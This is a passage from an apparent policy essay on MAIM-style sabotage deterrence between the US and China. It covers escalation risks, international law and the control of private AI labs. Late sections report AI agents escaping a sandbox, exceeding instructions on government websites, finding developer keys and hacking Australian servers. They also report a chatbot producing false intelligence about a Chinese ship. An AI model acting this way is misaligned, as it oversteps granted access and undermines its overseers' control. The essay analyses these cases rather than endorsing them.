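Successful deterrence could outweigh all this by reducing *q*. Early attack is the best choice when *q* is above about 19% in the second row and above about 9% in the third. If better sabotage deterred enough states from racing to cut *q* from 20% to 5%, a government would have no reason to attack on suspicion. If *q* fell only to 12%, the government would still have a reason to attack, though there would be fewer dangerous projects. A policy can therefore deter many bids for dominance and still leave governments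 more inclined to attack than before.

None of the published models isolates this effect. To isolate it, a modeler would have to solve the same game with and without a policy of sabotage deterrence, letting the policy change both how often states race and how easily they attack. The RAND model of the prisoner's dilemma leaves sabotage out, and Katzke and Futerman treat war as one of the costs of racing. Root starts with sabotage already available. These papers can show that a race creates a reason to attack, or that the option of sabotage can make things worse, but not how much of the danger in a real crisis would be due to MAIM.

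What experts tell governments about AI can also affect the risk of war. In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They think preventive war is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The newsletter Import AI (2025) summarised the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It described a dilemma for AI policy experts, who must either tell governments how much AI might change the world or mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful machines bring stability.

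With the original numbers, an attack on suspicion is better than doing nothing only if *q* is above 16%. A government that puts *q* at 2% will leave its rival alone, but it may start planning an attack if experts persuade it that the figure is 20%. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. But MAIM works only if governments are worried enough to make the threat and patient enough not to carry it out too soon.

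Ideally, before building better means of sabotage, states would keep each other patient by agreeing to allow inspections and leave their projects vulnerable. That would take them straight to the situation in the last row of the table, skipping the third. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a reluctant state to accept inspections. If they are right, the threat has to come first, and states will have to get through the period when it most rewards an early attack.

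## How could sabotage turn into war?

Governments unwilling to bomb a rival's datacentre may still try something milder, such as a hack that spoils a training run. That could lead to war, but only if officials on both sides made several bad decisions in a row. Suppose there are four such decisions and officials get each one wrong 10% of the time. A single incident then leads to war once in 10,000 times, and 200 incidents over a decade carry a total risk of about 2%. If officials get each decision wrong 30% of the time, the total risk is about 80%. These numbers are invented, and real decisions aren't independent, but the risk clearly depends heavily on how well governments judge each other's intentions under pressure.

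### From a small act to a large one

Suppose American spies hack the control system of a Chinese datacentre to find out how much power it uses, and so how large a training run it could support. Chinese engineers discover the intrusion. The spies could probably have used the same access to do damage, so Beijing has to guess what they intended. It assumes they were planning sabotage, and hacks American power stations so that it can threaten damage in return. Washington discovers this and has to decide whether China is preparing for war.

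The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, and part of the sequence has already happened. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. The United States didn't respond with force, but no crisis was under way to make the discovery look urgent.

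A war could even start over sabotage that never happened. A large training run might fail, and the engineers can't find the bug. Security officials suggest a rival tampered with it. The government thinks silence would invite more tampering, so it orders a similar operation against the rival. The rival, which has done nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and responds.

A government is more likely to blame sabotage for a failed training run if it already expected sabotage. Suppose 20% of large runs fail for ordinary reasons and 80% of sabotaged runs fail. A government that saw a 5% chance of sabotage before the run should raise its estimate to about 17% after a failure, while one that started at 30% should raise it to about 63%. This is a problem for MAIM, which deters states only if they expect sabotage. As a government makes its readiness to sabotage a rival more widely known, the rival will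 blame it for more accidents.

Sabotage by a third state could have the same effect. A country such as Russia could sabotage an American project and leave evidence that pointed to China, which would be easier than the preventive war that Hendrycks and Khoja worry about. If Washington believed the evidence and retaliated, both leading AI powers would lose time without any loss to Russia.

Russian hackers have made their attacks look like another country's in two ways. In 2018 they disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that another Russian group had taken over an Iranian group's hacking tools and infrastructure and used them to attack targets of its own choosing. Investigators saw through both deceptions, but not immediately, and a government that feared a recursion,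 in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors, might act before investigators had finished.

A government that already has a suspect can blame the wrong party even if nobody plants false clues. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible airstrikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

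Damage can also spread further than the attacker intended. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. An attack on AI datacentres could do more unintended damage, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing to the Pentagon as well as to hospitals, banks and AI developers.

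Suppose China cuts the power to a datacentre to interrupt a training run, without knowing that the site also processes data for American forces in the Pacific. Their commanders lose the service and can't tell whether an attack on Taiwan is about to begin, so they disperse their ships and aircraft. China now has to decide whether the Americans are protecting their forces or preparing to use them. The nuclear analyst James Acton uses the word "entanglement" for a similar danger, in which an attack on conventional forces damages sensors or communications that also serve nuclear ones.

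Finally, pride could lead to war. After a missile strike on a famous company's datacentre, the victim's leaders may retaliate against a target they consider equivalent, even though this can't bring the project back. The other government believes its strike only answered a bid for dominance and left the two sides even, so it retaliates too.

Leaders can sometimes stop this exchange after one round, but their subordinates can still make disastrous mistakes. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops, after warning the Iraqi government. The missiles killed no Americans, and both governments held back afterwards. But a few hours after the launch, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American response mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176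 people on board.

### Can mild sabotage serve as a warning?

Rehman and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that this kind of misreading would be common under MAIM. Nobody would know exactly when a rival's AI had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later added that the doctrine would lock in a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions.

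Hendrycks and Khoja's reply depends on states agreeing on an escalation ladder. If talks about red lines fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message" that a state has crossed a line. A government that loses a month's work to hacking still has time to reconsider before anyone fires a missile.

Research on cyberattacks supports half of this reply. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who compiled a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states, found that victims rarely responded with anything more severe and often didn't visibly respond. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with comparable effects.

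Many cases fit this pattern. After Russian spies got into American government networks through a software update from the company SolarWinds, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. After Iranian hackers disrupted government services in Albania in 2022, Albania considered asking its NATO allies to treat this as an attack on all of them, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. A cyberattack can even take the place of a military strike. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. A well-known exception is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

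So mild sabotage probably wouldn't lead straight to war. Whether it would work as a warning is much more doubtful. Cyberattacks seldom escalate partly because they are secret, often temporary and easy to deny, which lets a victim that doesn't want a fight pretend that nothing happened. The same qualities make them poor messages, because the victim may blame a bug or misunderstand what its rival wants. (Silence would also be harder for an AI company with shareholders, since American law generally requires listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks.)

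Stuxnet is the closest precedent, because it covertly sabotaged a programme that the attackers considered an intolerable threat. It didn't start a war. Iran kept enriching uranium, built up its own hacking forces and, according to American officials, attacked the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Israel and the United States still bombed the enrichment sites fifteen years after researchers discovered Stuxnet, though the sabotage didn't provoke the bombing.

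The record is limited as evidence about AI in two ways. The stakes were much lower, since Albania didn't expect that failing to hit back would let Iran dominate the world. And none of these governments had agreed on an escalation ladder with its attacker, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose. An agreement might well make an attack easier to interpret, as Iran's warning did in 2020. But the more rivals relied on small acts of sabotage as messages, the more damage a forged message could do. If Washington and Beijing had agreed that a spoiled training run meant "stop or we will go further", a Russian hacker or a software bug could spoil an American run and lead Washington to think China had made that threat.

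Some specialists think this scenario exaggerates the danger. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) treats the idea that a rival's superintelligence could create openings for a disarming preventive strike as an example of hype about military AI. That may be right about superintelligence, but governments can act on a mistaken belief, as the American military nearly did in 2026.

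### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the American military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The case did not involve sabotaging AI, and it is relevant here only because it combined bad intelligence, a nuclear-armed rival and very little time.

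Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

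One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but a similar mistake in 1993 ended without violence. The United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found none. China resented the affair for years. The United States made that mistake without AI, and an agreed inspection was a good way to discover it.

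AI made the 2026 mistake quicker to produce and more convincing, but *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that it happened under direct human supervision. A person chose the question, read the answer and sent out the report without catching the error. Somebody caught it by going back to the original intelligence. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

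The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns more broadly that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use for nuclear decisions. China could make similar mistakes. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Chinese military is buying AI systems to support its commanders' decisions, often on schedules of three to six months. The report recommends that the United States and China hold talks about using these systems responsibly, to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

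A false report about a secret recursion would probably be harder to catch than one about a ship, because somebody can eventually open a ship's containers. Evidence about a rival's AI research might consist of a few stolen messages and an estimate of a datacentre's power use, and secrecy rules might allow only a handful of officials to see the originals. A covert cyberattack also needs fewer people than a boarding operation, so fewer people could object.

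Officials don't always see correct intelligence in time, either. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the investigation of an American missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in February 2026. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its computer systems didn't share information properly.

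### Who would be acting in self-defence?

A government is more likely to retaliate, and to get help from allies, if it thinks it is the victim of aggression. Rehman and colleagues consider the threat of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as a proportionate response to a bid for dominance that "can be considered an act of war". This dispute is partly about words, since a threat can be both coercive and defensive, as nuclear deterrence is. But they also disagree about whether building something dangerous entitles other states to attack before anybody has used it.

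Under present law, sabotage usually doesn't turn into war. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so the Council won't authorise an attack on any of their projects. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

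Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Those who believe it can do so usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An unfinished AI project doesn't come close to meeting this standard. Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor didn't meet it either, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on it.

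Supporters of MAIM could make a better argument from the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of its experts thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if an attack was not imminent. A recursion might close that window. But the manual also requires that the other side has decided to attack, and a government or company might start a recursion without planning to attack anyone. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that international law sets no limits on a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Superintelligence might be much more dangerous than any existing weapon, but no state has accepted a limit on it.

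The fear of losing control of AI raises a different legal question, because an accident isn't an armed attack. International law allows a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent peril, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. In principle, this plea might excuse covert tampering with an AI that is improving itself out of control, but lawyers generally agree that it can't excuse an act of aggression such as bombing a datacentre.

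The law treats the steps of the ladder very differently, and so allows the target different responses.

| Act against an AI project | Probable legal status | What the target may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on its network | No general ban, though usually a crime in the target's own courts | Prosecute, expel diplomats, impose sanctions |
| Spoiling a training run without physical damage | Probably unlawful, but most lawyers would hesitate to call it force | Take countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful steps short of force that press the attacker to stop |
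| Wrecking chips or power equipment by hacking | Probably a use of force, and perhaps an armed attack if the damage is serious | Take countermeasures, or use force if it was an armed attack |
| Destroying the datacentre with missiles | An armed attack | Use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous because governments disagree about it. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but not on whether it was an armed attack. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. China could therefore wreck an American datacentre's cooling system, believing this to be a limited step on the escalation ladder, and Washington could claim a legal right to respond with missiles.

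Attribution also affects the risk of war. An honest mistake does not legally excuse a state that retaliates against the wrong country. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence partly because the United States hadn't proved that Iran was responsible for attacks on two ships. A careful government would therefore want to investigate before responding, which gives tempers time to cool, though a frightened government might ignore the law.

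The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a threat to use it. Publicly promising to bomb a rival's datacentre would therefore probably break the UN Charter before any attack. A cyber command that quietly prepared to disable the same datacentre would be on safer legal ground, but deterrence works better when the threat is public.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms will come to accept such sabotage, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but accepting nuclear deterrence never required the superpowers to tolerate attacks on their own territory in peacetime. A norm that let the United States sabotage a Chinese recursion would also let China sabotage an American one. It would reduce the risk of war only if Americans regarded the Chinese attack as legitimate when it came.

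Consent would solve the legal problem much more easily. If the United States and China signed an agreement that let each halt the other's recursion through a joint off-switch, using it within the agreed terms would not be an attack. Neither would then have to decide during a crisis whether a failed training run was an act of war, though they would still have to agree on what counted as a recursion.

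## Can threats between states govern AI built by private companies?

A threat from one government to another can restrain private AI developers only if the threatened government can restrain them. In 2026 the American government has little legal power to restrain its AI companies, and it learns much of what they are doing from the companies themselves. The Chinese government can stop a company more easily, but it may not find out in time that it needs to.

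Most accounts of sabotage deterrence avoid this problem by treating each country as a single player that chooses how fast its AI advances. Delaney makes this assumption openly, though he thinks it is only somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States, where many independent companies make the key decisions. He keeps it partly because he expects the US government to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging American projects. That seems likely, but it would come too late for deterrence, which has to work before the first attack.

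Abraham and colleagues build the same assumption into their prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a country sets its priorities and its companies follow, and the country can speed up at any time by moving resources away from reducing risk. They leave modeling private firms to future work, but note that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races. An American company may worry more about another American company than about China. Even if China promised to slow down, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google.

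China's leading developers also include private companies, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. The government has much more power over such companies, as it showed in November 2020, when regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But it doesn't direct all their research. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public and exempt systems that they use only internally, which would probably include an intelligence recursion.

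### Why not threaten the company?

A rival could try to frighten the company directly, but a company counts fewer of the losses than a government does. In the earlier payoff example, winning the race was worth 7 more than mutual restraint, a wrecked project meant a loss of 2, and threats against other things the state valued added a loss of 12. A government that counts all 14 should hold back once sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. A company that counts only its wrecked project should carry on until the chance reaches seven in nine. If the chance is one half, the company has reason to continue even though the government wants to stop. The company's owners would also suffer in a war, but they would share that harm with everyone else, whereas they alone would give up the profits by stopping.

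A threat between states has to reach a private company through its government. A Chinese warning can stop a training run in the United States only if the US government hears the warning and believes it, finds out which company is doing the work, has the power to stop that company, and gets it to obey.

### From a foreign warning to a halted training run

Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a government, because a company's engineers see it first and their managers may prefer to keep it quiet. A diplomatic warning reaches government officials, but they may not believe it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might mistake a serious warning for a bluff.

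Governments could fairly easily improve how a rival state's warning reaches AI companies. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The director of national intelligence also chairs a White House task force that meets the leading AI companies. A Chinese warning could therefore reach an official who both sees foreign intelligence and talks to the companies.

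That official might still not know what the companies were doing. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, according to Condon, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI warned the agencies involved. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If officials rely on a company and an outside evaluator to tell them what AI agents did on the government's own websites, they are unlikely to notice a secret change in how that company does its research.

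The US government was better informed about a discovery in cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Two days earlier, the White House had already said that such discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government had time to prepare, apparently because the two companies chose to tell it before they told the public.

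American law once required somewhat more. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if the order were still in force, its threshold would now miss many models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

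The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might fill part of the gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are its signatories, while Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the datacentres, did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and that asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to these, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

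| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The auditors may also check for the wrong thing from a rival state's point of view. The White House wants controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". A company could meet that standard while using carefully supervised AIs to design their successors.

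Even a well-informed president would need the authority to stop a training run. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A president today might try emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. But Congress did not design either to halt AI research, and the company could challenge the order in court. If AI were speeding up its own development tenfold, a two-month legal fight would allow 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

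The present administration doesn't seem to want such authority. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump said after meeting Xi that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

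Companies can stop quickly if they want to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment). OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of an agent getting around its restrictions, and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. Anthropic froze some of its own training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

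These pauses are good evidence that a company can halt its most advanced work without shutting down its business, but much weaker evidence that it would do so because a foreign government had threatened the company's home government. OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, and it kept the right to decide when its new safeguards were good enough for work to resume.

A pause at one company also does little to reassure a rival that fears the whole American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competing labs, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. By the count given earlier, America has at least a dozen frontier labs. If 12 labs each had a 95% chance of obeying a request to stop, and decided independently,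 the chance that all of them would obey is only 54% (0.95^12).

China would have trouble confirming the pause, too. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position could serve customers with the chips that a pause freed up. Its datacentres would then use about as much power as before, and satellite images would show little change.

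### When a company crosses the line by itself

A company can also provoke a foreign government without any decision by its own government. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Australian prime minister said the breach happened in June. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert argued that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision.

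Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the attack. Suppose the model had instead broken into a Chinese ministry when Chinese analysts already suspected OpenAI of starting a recursion. Beijing might conclude that the American government was using the model to spy. If Washington truthfully denied this, Beijing would learn that an American company had lost control of a capable AI, the other danger that MAIM gives states a reason to stop. Either explanation could make sabotage look more justified.

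A quick and detailed admission would help, because Beijing could compare it with its own records. OpenAI warned the American agencies whose websites its agents had misused. But a company might hesitate to tell a foreign ministry that its AI had broken in, especially if its lawyers expected a criminal case. Its government might also forbid it to share the details.

Successful private research can also alarm a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for weaknesses in cryptography without needing a government order, but once they had told the US government what they found, China had reason to wonder whether American spies would exploit those weaknesses. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They sensibly withheld their methods, but this left China unable to check that claim.

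These cases weaken the assumption that a dangerous project reveals a government's intentions. A company may start a recursion to make a better product than its competitors, and the White House may hear about it afterwards. China would then be threatening a government that had not sought dominance, though it might once it understood what the company had built.

### What would a rival have to hit?

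If a warning failed and China decided to sabotage the company's project, it could also disrupt other people's work, because AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Suppose a dangerous project uses 20% of the chips at a shared site. Cutting the site's power would interrupt four times as much unrelated work as dangerous work. The developer may be able to move to another cloud company, while a hospital with records at the same site may not. A cyberattack on the project's own software would be more selective, but it would require much better access.

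For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests policies such as building datacentres in remote places. A cloud company has other priorities, such as cheap power and good connections to customers, and it earns more by filling spare capacity than by reserving a site for one project. A government that wanted separate, remote sites would have to require them or pay for them.

Washington might fail to get companies either to leave their AI projects vulnerable or to protect them. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers leaving American AI open to attack as a way to reassure rivals. He points out that this would be physically hard because the industry is so large and has so much spare capacity, and politically hard because private firms own most of it. Powerful companies can also resist spending on protection when they see no need for it.

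Some of the computers that AI companies use are in other countries. In March 2026, Iran hit datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that belonged to Amazon, an American company. If China attacked an American project in Abu Dhabi, it would also be attacking the Emirates and would have to deal with both governments. Chinese companies also work abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models there and get around American limits on chip sales.

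When a company runs an AI project in a datacentre abroad, a rival state may not need sabotage to stop it. The United States could ask Malaysia to close a datacentre, or threaten to stop supplying the country with chips. The host government has police and courts to enforce the decision, and it may care less about the project than the company's home government does. This works only if the host government learns what the datacentre's customers are doing, which is difficult when they rent ordinary servers and bring their own data.

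An attack can't destroy an openly released model, since people around the world can keep copies, but it could still prevent the next version. Open release is also a poor way to gain a strategic monopoly, because rivals can download the model too. Misuse and loss of control are greater dangers, because someone else with enough chips could use the model to start a recursion. A rival worried about this would have to act before publication, and a company that expected to lose its datacentre might publish sooner to save its work.

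### When does a state answer for a company?

China might prefer to demand that Washington stop the company, and would have a stronger case if international law held the United States responsible for its actions. States are not automatically responsible for what private companies do on their territory. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

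The test for control is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but had not controlled them closely enough to be responsible for all their abuses. A one-page voluntary accord gives a government far less control than that. Adoption is easier to show. In 1980 the court held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because its leaders had endorsed the students who seized it. A president who boasted about a company's break-in at a Chinese ministry could similarly make the United States responsible.

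A state can also be at fault for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and said that no state may knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada was held responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land across the American border. By the same reasoning, if the US government knew that an American company's agents were breaking into Chinese networks and could stop them, it might break the law by doing nothing. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyber operations.

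A state's duty not to let activities on its territory harm other countries is harder to apply when an AI is recursively improving itself inside an American datacentre and hasn't yet harmed anyone abroad. China could argue that the duty also covers a serious risk of such harm, but that would stretch a rule that lawyers developed mainly for pollution and other physical damage, and China would need evidence of the risk. Even if China won the argument, a breach by the United States would not entitle it to use force.

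These rules can discourage oversight, because a government becomes responsible for its AI companies if it directs them and has a better excuse if it knows little about them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter, making its members responsible for what their companies do in space and requiring them to authorise and continually supervise it. Under a similar treaty on frontier AI, a rival would know which government to hold responsible, and governments would have to acquire any supervisory powers they lack.

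### How could governments gain control?

The simplest method is licensing. Congress could forbid companies to train or run the most capable systems without a licence. To hold one, a company might have to report how much of its research is done by AI without human help, admit inspectors, and prove that it could stop a project within hours. The government would then know more about these projects and have clear authority to act. Licensing would also cover companies that refused to sign a voluntary accord.

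Under a licensing system, a company might still move its research to a country with weaker rules, and officials would have to keep redefining which systems needed a licence. A government that licensed a project to have AI develop more capable AI could also no longer claim that the project was purely private. If Washington licensed one, China would have good reason to treat it as American policy.

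The government could go further and take over the frontier projects or merge them into one, so that a president who decided to stop could give the order directly. That might repair most of the chain at once. But a rival couldn't easily tell whether the government had taken control to slow the work down or to win the race. In the worked example on striking first, an immediate attack was worth −3 to a rival that saw a 10% chance that the project was dangerous, and 2 to one that saw a 20% chance. If nationalisation doubled a rival's suspicion in this way, it would make attacking attractive. A government that wanted control only to stop the work would do better to invite inspectors in before it took over.

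Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, want companies to help make the rules. They propose a cartel of leading states and AI firms that would agree on common standards and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. They reject rule by a single dominant state because AI is too widely spread. They also reject a deal between only the United States and China because other countries and private firms matter too much to leave out.

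The cartel would try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways that people can check. Policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space agencies launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground to carry heavier loads. These differences made it easy for inspectors to tell missiles from space rockets.

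Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified products, such as wood from well-managed forests. Companies also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry faced potential losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also provide help that companies can't easily supply themselves, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process against trade in conflict diamonds.

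These incentives look weaker for a frontier developer. The Pentagon can refuse to buy uncertified AI, but a company that expects to automate much of the civilian economy may accept the loss. When Basu wrote in September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such a company would give up a chance of winning the race only if exclusion cost it far more than $600 million a year. A cartel could also help its members keep out smaller competitors, a danger that Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in some forms of AI governance.

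The cartel proposal lists three conditions it needs to work. A member that cheats must not be able to keep its lead secret for long or gain very much from it. The first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. The rules must also avoid exposing company secrets where doing so would damage members' wider strategic positions. MAIM responds to the fear that the first two conditions will fail. If a short, secret recursion could bring dominance, a company or its government would have too much to gain by cheating, and the cartel would probably collapse when states needed it most.

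Its standards would also miss the project that worries rivals most, a recursion run by a private lab. A lab can do this without putting AI in a weapon, so a watermark on military systems would not reveal it. A cartel that wanted to stop recursion would need a rule about research and someone inside each company to check compliance. The auditors whom the six American companies have promised to hire could do some of this checking, but only if they were instructed to look for automated research and allowed to tell a foreign government what they found.

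## Are states behaving as the theory predicts?

So far, states are mostly not behaving as the theory predicts. If MAIM already described relations between the AI powers, governments would be spying heavily on one another's AI projects, preparing to sabotage them and warning one another about them, and the leader would be holding back for fear of attack. By December 2026 there was good public evidence of spying, indirect evidence of preparation for sabotage, and no evidence of warnings. The evidence also suggested that the leader was not holding back.

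### The public record

Spying on AI companies does little to support MAIM, because an ordinary technology race would also produce heavy espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. He did this in 2022 and 2023, before anyone had proposed MAIM, and a competitor would want such secrets for commercial reasons even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

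The public also learns about spying late, if at all. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and outsiders found out more than a year later from a newspaper. Almost nothing is publicly known about American spying on Chinese AI companies, but that would be true even if American agencies were doing a great deal of it.

Preparation for sabotage is harder to judge. Volt Typhoon's access to American energy and water networks could be used against datacentres, which need both, but American agencies didn't link it to AI projects. Iran attacked datacentres in March 2026, but during a war and with no evident interest in slowing a race to superintelligence. An intern, whom the Chinese company ByteDance fired in 2024, was responsible for the best-known case of deliberate interference with AI training.

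No government seems to have publicly accused another of sabotaging a frontier AI project. This is weak evidence that no such sabotage has happened, because covert sabotage, done well, looks like an accident. Hackers who have gained access to a datacentre but haven't yet used that access are even less likely to be discovered.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly threatened to disable the other's AI projects. Either could have done so privately without anyone outside the two governments knowing. But an effective threat should change the other government's behavior, which is harder to hide.

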